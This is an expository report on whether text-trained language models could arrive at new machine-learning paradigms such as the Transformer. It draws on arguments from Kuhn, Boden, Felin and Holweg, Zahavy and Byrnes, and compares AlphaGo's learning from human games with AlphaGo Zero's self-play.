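# Whether new machine-learning paradigms can arise from data-driven learning alone

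## The question and the terms it needs

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which computer systems learn from examples or practice instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its best-known products are language models, which learn to predict text from a very large body of human writing and use that skill to answer questions, write software and hold conversations. People now use them for research, including research on machine learning. It is an open question whether this kind of learning could produce new ideas as fundamental as those the field rests on, or whether such ideas have to come from experiment, experience of the world, or a way of learning that nobody has built yet.

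In 2017, researchers at Google published the Transformer, a neural network design that most leading language models have used since. *A method for empirical back-testing of AI's ability to self-improve*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes training a language model on everything people had written up to 2016. If someone then asked that model for a better neural network design, would the Transformer be among its answers?

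### How a language model learns

A neural network is a large mathematical function built from simple units in layers. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, describes training as a process in which an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes a mistake, so that it does better. The architecture is the plan of the network, which specifies which units feed which others and in what order the computation runs. The Transformer is an architecture built almost entirely from attention, an earlier mechanism that lets the network give more influence to the parts of the input that matter most. People usually fix the architecture before training starts, and training then adjusts only the weights. A model trained this way that proposed the Transformer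 would be proposing the kind of thing that its own training left fixed.

For language models the basic exercise is next-token prediction, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Gundersen, in *A History of Large Language Models*, works through it with a sentence by Virginia Woolf: "Intellectual freedom depends upon material things." The network receives "Intellectual" and has to give a probability to every word in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The right answer is "freedom". Say the network gives it 2%. The training procedure turns this into a penalty, called the loss, of −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, and nudges the weights in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. Once the network gives "freedom" 5%, the loss is down to about 3.0. Then comes "Intellectual freedom", with "depends" to predict, and so on through the sentence and through the rest of the corpus. The probability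 that the model gives to a whole text is the product of these steps:

p(w₁, …, w_T) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

Training makes that product as large as it can for the texts in the corpus. To write new text, the program draws a next token according to the probabilities it assigns, adds it to the text and repeats.

A context window is the stretch of text that a model can read at one time. In Gundersen's example, it holds only two words, so when the model predicts "upon", it can see "freedom depends" but can no longer see "Intellectual". Current windows are far longer, but they have the same kind of limit. The model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so whatever it picks up during a conversation has to fit in the window.

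Pretraining is next-token training on a corpus, and it produces a base model. Developers then train the model further, which is called post-training. Some of this is more next-token training on chosen examples. Some of it is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make rewarded attempts more likely. The reward may come from people who say which of two answers they prefer. It may also come from an automated check, such as whether the final answer to a sum is correct or whether a piece of code passes its tests. Researchers call this second kind a verifiable reward.

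### Two senses of "data-driven"

"Data-driven learning" can refer to both pretraining and RL, which causes a good deal of confusion. In the narrow sense, it means learning from what people have written. In the broad sense, it also includes learning from data the system generates by acting, such as the results of playing a move, running a program or attempting a proof. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) call what people have written "human data" and what the system generates by acting "experience". A Physics World report on a lecture by Silver compares learning from human data to a student cramming for an exam, and learning from experience to a baby exploring its world.

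Somebody who asks whether data-driven learning could have found the Transformer may be told "yes" in the broad sense of the term and understand it as "yes" in the narrow sense. AlphaProof, a system for proving mathematical theorems, shows how much the two senses can differ. According to Silver and Sutton, it started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, and its RL algorithm then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. Proofs from experience therefore outnumbered human proofs by about a thousand to one, but that ratio doesn't measure how much each contributed, since the human proofs may have made the rest possible.

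The two categories also overlap. Silver and Sutton concede in a footnote that they are "not exact opposites", since a dog learns entirely from experience, but people are part of what it experiences. Human writing also contains many reports of experiments, and a corpus that ends in 2016 includes a great many machine-learning papers with their tables of results. A model trained on it has a lot of second-hand experience, but it cannot run an experiment to get a result that nobody has written down.

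Today's leading models learn in both ways. Anthropic (2026) reports that it pretrained Claude Opus 5.5, its leading model, on large and diverse datasets and then put it through substantial post-training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for that company's flagship, credits the model to work across pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL) and alignment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*, the safety documentation for an earlier model, states that the company's reasoning models learn to reason through RL. OpenAI's announcement that Astra has helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics is therefore evidence about the combined effect of these methods. Pretraining may have produced most of the ability, with RL only eliciting it, but the success alone cannot show whether this is so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly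 from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. The most impressive recent results are thus rather poor evidence on the narrow question. Failures are somewhat better evidence. If a model with both kinds of training cannot do something, it would be a little surprising if pretraining alone were enough, but it is possible, because post-training can also narrow the range of what a model writes.

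The word "text" is also ambiguous. Anthropic lists synthetic data, which other models generated, among its training data. A developer can also train a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", which is called distillation. If the teacher was trained by RL, some of what it learned by trial and error reaches the student as ordinary-looking prose. The narrow question therefore keeps its meaning only if people wrote the corpus.

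### What counts as a paradigm

The word *paradigm* comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, whose book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* appeared in 1962. Kuhn thought that scientists spend most of their time on what he called normal science, in which an accepted achievement supplies both the puzzles and the methods for solving them. Results that do not fit accumulate, and eventually some researchers propose a replacement. If the field adopts it, scientists change their views of which problems are worth solving and what counts as a solution. Kuhn also held that evidence and logic do not force this choice when scientists have to make it. A new paradigm usually has few results at first, so its early followers adopt it in the hope that it will succeed.

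Critics complained that Kuhn used the word "paradigm" in too many ways, and in a postscript to the second edition he separated two of them. A paradigm can be everything a scientific community shares, including its theories, instruments and standards, or it can be a single piece of work that others take as their model. The Transformer is plainly a paradigm in the second sense, but it is doubtful in the first, because researchers went on using neural networks and adjusting weights to reduce a loss. Gundersen remarks that at the conceptual level there is "really no difference" between a language model that Bengio and colleagues published in 2003 and today's frontier models, since both learn by predicting the next word. By a strict Kuhnian standard, the Transformer could therefore count as very good normal science.

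Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* shows the same difficulty with a list of landmarks on the way to current systems: neural networks in the 1950s, multilayer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the Transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and, in 2024, models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The post treats these as branchings of an evolutionary tree and raises the question of how much of a new paradigm artificial general intelligence needs. Degree matters just as much here, because a new idea could leave every earlier branching in place, as the 2024 models did, or replace nearly everything, if it were as deep as the neural network.

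A workable definition for machine learning lies between these extremes. A paradigm is an architecture, an objective (the quantity that training is meant to raise or lower) or a learning method on which most later work in the field builds. The Transformer and RL for reasoning qualify, but a better schedule for the size of the training steps does not. Awkwardly, this definition means that an idea becomes a paradigm only through what other people later do with it. Someone in 2016 could have written down the right design as one among many, but could not have identified it as the next paradigm.

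In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden offers a different measure, based on how an idea relates to earlier ones. She describes three ways people can create. They can combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. They can explore an accepted style of thinking, which she calls a conceptual space, and find ideas in it that nobody has had. Or they can transform the space by changing one of its rules, which allows thoughts that were impossible before. One of her examples is the chemist August Kekulé, who gave up the assumption that carbon atoms form open chains and arrived at the ring structure of benzene.

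In machine learning, trying a network with twice as many layers is exploration, and applying a known RL method to a pretrained language model is combination. The Transformer is harder to classify because it put together existing parts, which looks like combination, but also stopped processing sentences one word at a time, which looks like transformation. How people classify it will largely determine whether they expect a text-trained model to arrive at it. Language models can clearly produce combinations that nobody has written before. Transformation is more doubtful, because the people who wrote the corpus mostly took for granted the rules that a transformation would drop. This doubt is less decisive than it looks, because once a rule is in print, it is easy to write "suppose we drop it", although knowing which rule to drop is harder and was presumably Kekulé's difficulty.

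Boden also distinguishes ideas new to the mind that has them from ideas new in history. If a model trained on a corpus ending in 2016 came up with the Transformer today, it would be creative only in the first sense. That is enough for this report's question, as long as the model did not get the idea from later writing.

### Three steps and four conditions

A discovery takes at least three steps. Somebody has to propose the idea, stating it precisely enough that another person could build or test it. Somebody has to select it from its rivals as the one worth the effort. And somebody has to establish it by showing that it works.

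Wheeled luggage is an example. In 1970 Bernard Sadow, an American luggage executive, applied for a patent on a suitcase with four small wheels and a strap for towing. Proposing it was easy, because wheels and suitcases were both old and other inventors had patented wheeled luggage decades earlier. Selecting it was harder, because there were other solutions to a heavy bag, such as porters, folding trolleys and lighter materials, and the wheels could go in several places. Sadow's version sold but tended to wobble. In 1987 Robert Plath, an airline pilot, stood the case upright on two wheels and gave it a long handle. Only use in real airports could establish that his arrangement was better.

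A standard language model gives every possible next token some probability above zero, so in principle it can write any text, including the 2017 Transformer paper, given enough tries. Asking whether it could produce an idea is therefore meaningful only with a limit on the number of tries. If a model lists a thousand designs and a judge who knows the later history picks the one that resembles the Transformer, the model proposed that design, but the judge selected it.

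The second question about any case is what the system could learn from or be corrected by. Four conditions cover most cases.

| Condition | What may teach or correct the system | What it could do about the suitcase |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | What people have written up to some date | State the idea, since wheels, cases and travellers' complaints are all in print |
| Text plus model review | The same, with criticism or ranking by a language model | Throw out weak versions, for instance by arguing from mechanics that a tall case on a narrow base will tip |
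| Text plus experiment | The same, with the results of new trials | Build three versions and pull them across a station floor |
| Experience alone | The outcomes of its own actions, with no human record | Learn by hauling loads that rolling beats dragging, after it has literally reinvented the wheel |

Model review and experiment both give the system an answer, but a reviewing model that has read the same books can only bring out what the books imply. That can be enough in mathematics, where a valid proof establishes the result without an experiment. At present there is no such proof that one network design will outperform another at a given size, so researchers train both to find out. Gwern writes in *You Could Have Invented Transformers* that the Transformer came from "a huge amount of trial-and-error". If that is right, its inventors worked under the third condition, while the model in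 the question, which had only read up to 2016, falls under the first.

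## Arguments that a model of human text cannot reach a new paradigm, and the replies

Several researchers have argued that a model trained only on text could not reach a new paradigm, however much text it had and however many attempts it made. One argument concerns what next-token training rewards, and another the need to believe in a new idea before the evidence supports it. A third comes from information theory, and a more recent one concerns what a network can learn while its weights stay fixed. The replies vary considerably in strength.

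### The training objective

Pretraining lowers the average of the −ln penalty for each word, which is called the cross-entropy loss:

L(q) = −E[ln q(next word | text so far)]

Here q stands for the model's probabilities, and the average E runs over everything people write. If p stands for the frequencies with which people actually continue a text, the loss splits into two parts:

L(q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

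H(p) is the entropy of human writing, the uncertainty about the next word that remains even when the frequencies are known exactly. No model can reduce it. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the human frequencies. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. The loss is therefore lowest when the model continues every text exactly as people do.

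One argument is that next-token training penalises a model for making a better prediction than most writers did. Suppose that in 2016, 90% of writers completed "the best network for translation is" with a recurrent network, 9% with a convolutional one and 1% with something else. A model that copies these frequencies has an average loss of about 0.36 at this point. If "something else" is right, and another model infers this and gives it 50%, that model's loss is about 0.99, so training would push it back towards the majority. On this argument, a perfectly trained model would depart from the accepted view exactly as rarely as the writers do.

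The mathematics is correct, but it implies less than it may appear to. Some writers are about to have a good idea. Given a text that points clearly enough to such a writer, a model that matched human frequencies perfectly would continue as that writer would. In principle, then, a perfect model would be as inventive as the people whose writing it models, although no real model reaches this optimum.

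Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the early 2000s, goes further in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), pointing out that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The writer could easily make the list by multiplying pairs of primes. But a model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict what comes next, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. Similarly, scientists writing a results section copy down a number from an experiment they ran, whereas the model has to give that number a probability without having run anything.

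A corpus that ends in 2016 contains many tables in which one network design beats another, and a model that could predict the winners would have a lower loss. Next-token training therefore rewards the kind of judgement needed to select a design, at least for designs that people had already tried. The loss does not limit a model to the ability of the people who wrote the text, and models that imitate human chess players can outplay them.

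Training may still not get that far. Yudkowsky, who gave the example, doesn't expect a language model to learn to factor large numbers from such lists. Even a model with excellent judgement would tend to answer a direct question as its sources would. A user could try to get round this by describing an untried design and asking it to predict the results. But researchers mostly publish designs that worked, so a faithful model of their papers would probably predict that almost any proposed design will beat the previous best.

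### Beliefs that go against the evidence

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, imagine a language model in 1633, the year the Inquisition tried Galileo. It has been trained on everything published until then and is asked whether the Earth moves round the Sun. Most of its texts follow Aristotle and Ptolemy in putting the Earth at the centre, and only a few follow Copernicus. Felin and Holweg hold that a language model can judge whether a claim is true only by how often its texts make it, so the model would dismiss Galileo's view as a delusion. They argue that it also couldn't distinguish his view, which only looked deluded, from the astronomer Tycho Brahe's belief in astrology, which really was a delusion.

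More broadly, Felin and Holweg think new knowledge depends on what they call data-belief asymmetry, a belief that goes beyond the evidence available at the time, because somebody has to believe in an idea strongly enough to collect evidence that does not exist yet. Psychologists usually treat this asymmetry as a fault. Felin and Holweg's main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no flying bird weighs more than 50 pounds and concluded that human flight was impossible. Lord Kelvin agreed that no machine heavier than air could fly. The aviation pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in an attempt in 1896, and Samuel Langley's machine failed in front of a crowd in 1903, nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded. Anyone who believed only what this evidence supported would have given up. The Wrights divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and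 so knew what they had to measure.

In *The Einstein AI model*, Wolf, a co-founder of the AI model hosting company Hugging Face, draws a similar conclusion from his own career. He did extremely well at school but then found that he was a mediocre researcher, because he could not invent anything that was not already in a book. He thinks language models have the same limitation. They fill gaps between things people already know, while Copernicus went against what was, in effect, his whole training set. Wolf's claim is weaker than Felin and Holweg's. He blames the way developers train and test models, with hard questions that have known answers, and leaves open that other incentives could produce a model that questions what it has read.

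Zahavy (2026), who works at Google DeepMind and contributed to the theorem-proving system AlphaProof, makes a more precise version of this argument in *LLMs can't jump*. He distinguishes deduction, which applies a known rule to a case, from induction, which extracts a rule from many cases and their results, and abduction, which invents an explanation for a surprising result. He argues that language models lack a mechanism for abduction. His test case is Einstein's general theory of relativity. Physicists had verified that inertial and gravitational mass are equal to about one part in a billion, and Newton's laws fitted almost everything. An unseen planet could explain the one known anomaly, a small drift in Mercury's orbit. A system that learns by reducing its prediction error would therefore have had almost no error to reduce. Einstein started from the idea that acceleration and gravity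 are locally indistinguishable, which he reached by imagining what a falling person would feel.

Zahavy concedes that a language model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's physical assumptions. It might also detect that Newton's absolute time conflicts with a constant speed of light, and it could find mistakes like the one that delayed Einstein and his collaborator Marcel Grossmann by two years. The remaining step is to reach the new assumptions, and he proposes simulated physical worlds in which a system can act for this purpose. He limits this proposal to the physical sciences and says that mathematics or computer science would need something else in place of physical sensation.

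That restriction matters for machine learning, where the situation in 2016 was unlike that of physics in 1907. Researchers had an error signal, because they measured translation quality and the cost of training and knew that both could be improved. Even if Zahavy is right that Einstein had no gradient to follow, his argument gives little reason to think that a better network design would require the same kind of leap.

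The Galileo example is also weaker than it first appears, because the imagined model would have both Copernicus's 1543 book and Galileo's own *Dialogue* of 1632 in its corpus. It would not need to propose that the Earth moves, only to choose that idea over its rivals. That is still difficult, and most educated people in 1633 chose wrongly. The Vatican Observatory's *Galileo Condemned by AI* notes how closely the model's imagined verdict resembles the Inquisition's verdict that the idea was "foolish and absurd in philosophy". A model that agreed with the Inquisition would be doing about as well as most readers of the same books. Galileo's telescope and the Wrights' gliders also gave them observations that the existing texts lacked. Felin and Holweg would not deny this, since they regard theory as a guide to experiment. They also admit to picking a case in which an apparent delusion was true.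 A language model can easily produce beliefs that contradict the evidence, but nearly all of them will be wrong.

Their remaining claim is that a model's view of what is true depends only on frequency. This is roughly right about what a base model is likely to say when asked. But it doesn't establish a limit on what a model can work out, because a claim can be rare in the corpus and still follow from the rest of it. The texts of 1633 also included records of where the planets had been seen, and a network that computed the positions correctly would predict those records better, whatever the philosophers said. No experiment shows that a model would learn astronomy in this way, although researchers have begun to train models on old text only. A much smaller experiment does test whether a network can learn something that never appears in its training signal.

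Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained small Transformers on a cellular automaton, which is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes step by step according to a fixed rule. In the main case, a cell's next value depends on itself and its two neighbours. It becomes 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and otherwise 0. There are eight possible patterns of three cells, and Gray withheld the correct answer for one of them wherever it occurred. If the hidden pattern is 111, the rest of the rule looks like this:

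| Pattern | Cells that differ from 111 | Next value |
|---|---|---|
| 110, 101, 011 | 1 | 0 |
| 100, 010, 001 | 2 | 1 |
| 000 | 3 | 0 |

The right answer for 111 is 1. A method that guesses from the most similar known patterns will answer 0, because the three nearest patterns all have that value. A majority vote of all seven known patterns also gives 0, by four to three. Gray proves that a broad class of similarity-based methods must fail here. However, the network did receive indirect evidence of the hidden answer. It had to predict four steps in a row, using its own predictions for each step as input to the next. A wrong value for 111 at one step therefore spoilt the predictions for nearby cells at the next, and Gray did correct those predictions.

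A Transformer with two layers sometimes recovered the missing answer. After 50 passes through the training data, 8 of 80 runs had succeeded. Gray then took the patterns on which the network had failed at first and trained for 220 passes, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. All ten runs succeeded with a rule that used five cells and left 24 of its 32 patterns visible. When the network had to predict only one step ahead, so that wrong guesses had no later consequences, none of ten runs succeeded, and accuracy on the hidden patterns was 63.1%, about what a constant guess would achieve.

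In another test, Gray used ordinary next-token training on chains of two operations on whole numbers, such as a logical OR followed by a shift. Each training set left out one of the 49 possible pairs. On the four missing pairs Gray examined most closely, average accuracy ranged from 28% to 73%, and it fell by roughly half when the network did not have to write out its intermediate steps.

These results refute the claim that a Transformer can learn only what resembles its examples, but their relevance to new paradigms is modest. The missing item was one line of a simple rule, and the other lines appeared constantly in training. Gray also confirmed that the visible data fully determined the hidden answer once two steps were available, so the network inferred something the data already implied. Human writing is far noisier, and Gray does not claim that any large language model learns from it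 in this way.

Felin and Holweg, and also Zahavy, refer to ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require the solver to infer a hidden rule from a few examples. In 2024 Felin and Holweg mentioned it as a way to expose systems that only repeat memorised answers. Zahavy treats it as a test of the logical part of abduction but not of physical imagination. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5* that this Anthropic model scored a verified 97.5% on the original version of the test. The score is evidence against the idea that language models cannot make such inferences at all, but it does not show what pretraining on human text alone can achieve, because Anthropic's models also go through extensive post-training.

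### Information about the world

Felin and Holweg also argue that a language model's inputs are things people have already written, so its outputs can only reflect what people know so far. Information theory has an exact version of this thought, called the data-processing inequality. Let W be some unknown fact about the world, C the corpus and Y whatever the model writes. If the corpus is the only route by which W can influence Y, then

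I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; C)

The mutual information I(W; Y) is the number of bits by which seeing Y reduces uncertainty about W. The inequality is a theorem about any processing, so it holds for every kind of model and every length of reasoning.

Suppose a thousand network designs are equally likely to be the best. Identifying the best one takes about 10 bits of information. If a perfect reasoner could use the literature to rule out only 900 of them, the literature contains about 3.3 of those bits, and no further reasoning from it can supply the other 6.6. Training the remaining hundred designs and comparing the results would supply them, because experiments provide information about the world that the literature lacks.

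This theorem limits a model's ability to select and establish a new paradigm, but not its ability to propose one. It allows a text-trained model to include the Transformer in a long list of designs, but the model would have no basis, beyond what the literature implied, for choosing it over the others.

The more interesting reply is that a result can be implied by the data and still be unknown until someone computes it. Mutual information describes an ideal reasoner with unlimited time. In Yudkowsky's list of primes, each product completely determines its two factors, so a reader who sees the product has all the information about them in the technical sense, but can't use it until somebody does the computation. Similarly, the axioms of mathematics already determine the theorems. AlphaProof's hundred million new proofs added no information to the rules of logic, but they contained a lot that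 nobody had known. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi et al., 2026) tries to measure this difference. It defines epiplexity as the structure in data that an observer with limited computation can learn, as opposed to what looks like noise to that observer. By this measure, unlike the classical one, computation can create information.

As evidence on the other side, Felin and Holweg cite a 2024 finding by Shumailov and colleagues that models trained on their own output rapidly get worse. This is to be expected when nothing checks the output, because each round loses some of the original corpus through sampling errors and doesn't replace it. AlphaProof could improve from its own output because a program rejected invalid proofs. The finding therefore shows that training on unchecked output is dangerous, but not that a model can never learn from its own output.

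The force of the information argument in machine learning depends on how much one can work out about a new design on paper. Anyone with the description of a network can calculate how many operations it needs and how many of them can run at the same time, both of which greatly affect the cost of training. But one can rarely tell from existing theory whether the training procedure will find good weights. Published results help narrow the possibilities, since they contain regularities that no single researcher has had time to notice. It seems likely that the literature of 2016 implied more than anyone had inferred from it, but that it still left several serious candidates.

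### Concepts that need new weights

All the replies so far assume that a model can keep thinking productively after training ends. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, challenged this assumption in March 2026. He focuses on continual learning, meaning learning that keeps changing the learner so that new knowledge can build on earlier new knowledge. One of his examples is the deep Q-network, a 2013 program that started with random weights and learned to play Atari games by trial and error. Another is a person who spends twenty years becoming an expert. Both learners end up with abilities that nobody had demonstrated to them, which Byrnes attributes to lasting changes in their weights, or in whatever corresponds to weights in a brain.

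He then imagines a Transformer that learns to imitate a deep Q-network playing the game Breakout. It is shown the network's play from the first random moves through a million steps of improvement, and it learns to predict each move. Its weights then stay fixed, and it has to continue playing in the same manner. The real Q-network would keep improving over the next ten million moves, but Byrnes says the imitator would not improve to the point of playing far better than anything it had been shown.

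Byrnes's reason concerns the hypotheses that the imitator can represent. An ideal learner that considered every possible program would eventually find the true one, a Q-network together with the rule that updates its weights, but a Transformer can only find the closest match among the settings of its own weights. To continue the improvement, it would have to reproduce millions of changes to another network's weights using only its own temporary activations. Byrnes grants that a network can mimic a few such updates while reading its input, but he thinks the only practical way to find out what millions of them produce is to carry them out, and a system that does so is no longer an imitator. He also thinks that searching automatically for a suitable learning procedure would not help much, because the space of possible procedures is too large.

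Human writing comes from people who were learning as they wrote. Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate someone as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying an established subject, because its corpus includes people at both stages. He thinks it cannot imitate the process that leads a person, over years, to a subject that does not exist yet. He illustrates this with the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written about. If real geniuses were sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of a hundred years, they would come out with new sciences and new schools of philosophy. Byrnes does not believe that a population of language models with fixed weights would, however long their context windows.

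He also describes an experiment that could in principle test this. Researchers would remove linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, from a training corpus, along with everything that depends on it, and train a language model on what is left. They would then put several linear algebra textbooks into its context window and ask it hard questions that the books do not answer directly. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail, though he says nobody has run the experiment. Almost every sentence in such a book relates one unfamiliar concept to another. To understand eigenvectors, the model must first understand matrix multiplication, and before that, matrices. Each word it writes comes from a single pass through its layers, so it has to build up the whole sequence of concepts within that pass, then do so again for the next word because its weights have not changed.

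The most substantial reply is that a model can write down its reasoning. A single pass has a fixed number of layers, but later passes can build on the intermediate conclusions the model has written, so the number of successive steps has no fixed limit. Defenders of this view add that a Transformer stores intermediate results for every word it has read and uses them when processing later words. A clear explanation of what a matrix is, written once by the model for its own use, could then have much the same effect as a change in the weights. RL could train models to write such explanations well, notice when one has not helped, and try another.

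Byrnes answers that the model's notes are just more text in the context window, in effect an extra chapter of the textbook. If no textbook can explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a reader who has never seen a matrix, the notes can't either. Results from the upper layers reach the lower ones only through the words the model writes, so the results stored in the lower layers contain little of what the model worked out. Notes help a human student because studying has changed her. If someone had given her the notes on the first day, she would still have needed weeks of study. His critics reply that he has not shown that no sufficiently helpful text exists. This seems right, though they have not produced such a text.

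*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) gives some idea of how much a model can do in one pass. It tests models on a star-shaped graph, in which several chains of points, all of the same length, run outwards from a centre. The model reads a list of the links and the name of the point at the end of one chain, and it has to give the first point on that chain. Since the chains are all alike, the model can only find the answer by tracing the links one after another. The researchers corrected only the final answer and trained each model on chains of a single length, so it could not work its way up from shorter chains.

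A small Transformer with eight layers discovered how to do this for chains of up to three steps, and adding layers did not help. The vastly larger Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o reached five steps after further training on the task. Xu and colleagues could not further train GPT-5.4, the most capable model in the study (since replaced by OpenAI), but it reached seven steps with a few worked examples in its prompt. Carrying out a method was easier than discovering it, since models that had found the method on shorter chains could apply it to chains of up to eight steps, on which direct training had failed. Models taught to write out the tracing step by step solved chains of twenty steps after only 20 training updates.

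The study supports Byrnes's view that a single pass allows few successive steps and that much larger models gain only a little. It also supports his critics' view that writing out steps removes this limit, at least for this task. But the researchers supplied the method, and every written step used an idea the models already had, namely that one point connects to another. Byrnes's prediction is about notes on concepts the model does not have, which the graph task does not test.

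Other replies try to show that imitators do sometimes learn how to learn. Some researchers have trained Transformers on recordings of RL programs learning, and reported that the trained models keep improving at new tasks while their weights stay fixed. Byrnes objects that these experiments do not distinguish learning a method of learning from learning good moves by watching. He suggests ending the recordings while the teacher is still mediocre and seeing whether the imitator goes on to surpass it. When he put this to a reader who had cited one such experiment as a counterexample, the reader first pointed to a graph, then agreed that he had misread it. Another reader reported that a small network with a running memory, trained on sequences of 50 steps, had learned to imitate a strategy for choosing among slot machines and had kept learning up to step 100. But that strategy is only a short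 formula, far simpler than a method that changes millions of weights.

Developers could also let the weights change, either by training a model on its own best notes or by using recent techniques that convert a document directly into a small adjustment to the weights. Byrnes regards a regularly retrained model as a different kind of system, in which the continual learning comes from the program that updates the weights. He doubts that a closed group of language models could get useful new concepts into their own weights this way, but he offers this as a prediction without proof. He also says his argument does not imply that language models are stupid or that they could not lead to superintelligence.

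As evidence, Byrnes points to the billions of dollars that companies spend on training data, and to reports that models fall back on familiar concepts when the work becomes truly original. Both are consistent with his view, but also with the milder view that models can learn from the context window, though inefficiently. OpenAI's Astra has helped solve open problems, but this does not settle the question, because one can prove a new theorem using only old concepts.

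His argument is probably stronger against a long series of new ideas than against a single one. Some of his critics say that AI research may progress without anything as deep as a new linear algebra, since the field already has well-developed concepts and many untried ways to use them. The Transformer seems to be an example, since attention and its other main parts had been published by 2016 and would have been in the training data of a model from that time. But each later idea that depended on the new design would be further from anything in that data, and the developers would eventually have to retrain the model.

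## Go and chess: learning from human games and learning from play

Board games allow a cleaner comparison between learning from human records and learning from experience than language does. Researchers can train the same network in both ways, then play the two versions against each other to see which is stronger. The main example is Go, in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board than the other.

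*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from human experts' games and then from playing against itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) divides the training into stages. First, a fast network and a more accurate one learned to predict the experts' moves. Reinforcement learning then improved the accurate one through games against itself, and another network learned from those games to estimate who would win. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the human games supplied 30 million positions, and AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. That victory alone does not show how much each kind of learning contributed.

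In October 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that it started from random play and, after three days of practice, beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. The computer scientist Satinder Singh concluded that systems based on RL "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise" (Axios, *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans*, 2017). The match alone is weak support for this, because DeepMind had also made other changes, such as combining two networks into one and no longer playing out fast random games to judge a position. Silver and Hassabis attribute most of the gain to the learning algorithm, but a fair test has to keep the network the same.

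### One network, two kinds of training

DeepMind ran such a test as part of the same research. It trained one copy of AlphaGo Zero's network on about 30 million positions from human games, and another by self-play, which is practice against itself. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), a book on how such programs work, gives approximate results after 70 hours:

| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
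|---|---|---|
| Playing strength (Elo rating) | More than 500 points lower | Over 4,000 |
| Moves of strong human players predicted correctly | 53% | 49% |
| Mean squared error in predicting who won human games | 0.21 | 0.18 |

On the Elo scale, a player with a 500-point lead is expected to win about 95% of games. The human-trained copy led at first, coming close to 3,000 points within a few hours, while self-play took almost 15 hours to reach that level. But the human-trained copy stopped improving after about 40 hours.

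The stronger player was worse at predicting human moves, presumably because it avoided the inferior moves that people choose. This is a real example of the mismatch behind the cross-entropy argument, since judging the networks by how well they predicted human moves would have favoured the weaker player. The last row of the table may matter more for research. It shows that the network that had never seen a human game was better at predicting who won human games, even though the human record includes the winners. Scientific papers also report outcomes, and the Go result suggests that a system can learn much less from reading about outcomes than from producing them.

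More human games might have narrowed the gap. *Neural Networks for Chess* discounts this possibility because the human-trained copy already predicted human moves better and still played worse. That reasoning seems right for choosing moves, but less clearly right for judging who is ahead. The book also points out that DeepMind made this comparison only for Go. Chess databases contain far more positions, and the margins between strong chess programs are smaller.

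The result also does not show that human games do harm. According to Silver and Hassabis, Master, a later version of AlphaGo that also started from human games, reached about 4,800 points, and AlphaGo Zero reached a little over 5,000 after 40 days. Starting from human games apparently held Master back only slightly. The human-trained copy in DeepMind's test fell much further behind because it never practiced by playing games itself.

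### How self-play produces new training data

For any board position, AlphaGo Zero's network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before it moves, the program checks these estimates with a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree of possible continuations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves that the network rates highly, that have turned out well so far in the search, or that have rarely been tried. When the simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates that position, and the program uses the value to update its estimate of every move that led there. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that the program runs 1,600 simulations for each move.

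Suppose the network gives move A 60% and move B 30%. The search tries A a few hundred times and keeps finding that the opponent can capture a group of stones, so it turns to B. It might end with 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on B and 320 on A. These proportions, 75% for B and 20% for A, form a new set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's own because it takes account of the replies. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Each position then gives a training example (s, π, z), and the training procedure changes the weights to reduce

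loss = (z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) ln p(a)

plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large. The first part moves the estimate v towards the actual result. The second part is the same kind of cross-entropy loss that language models are trained on, except that the search supplies the right answer instead of a human writer. AlphaGo Zero is therefore also an imitator, but it imitates a player slightly better than itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes the same effect in AlphaZero, a successor that also learned chess: thanks to the search, its new games are slightly better than those already in its training data. Training on them improves the network, which improves the next search.

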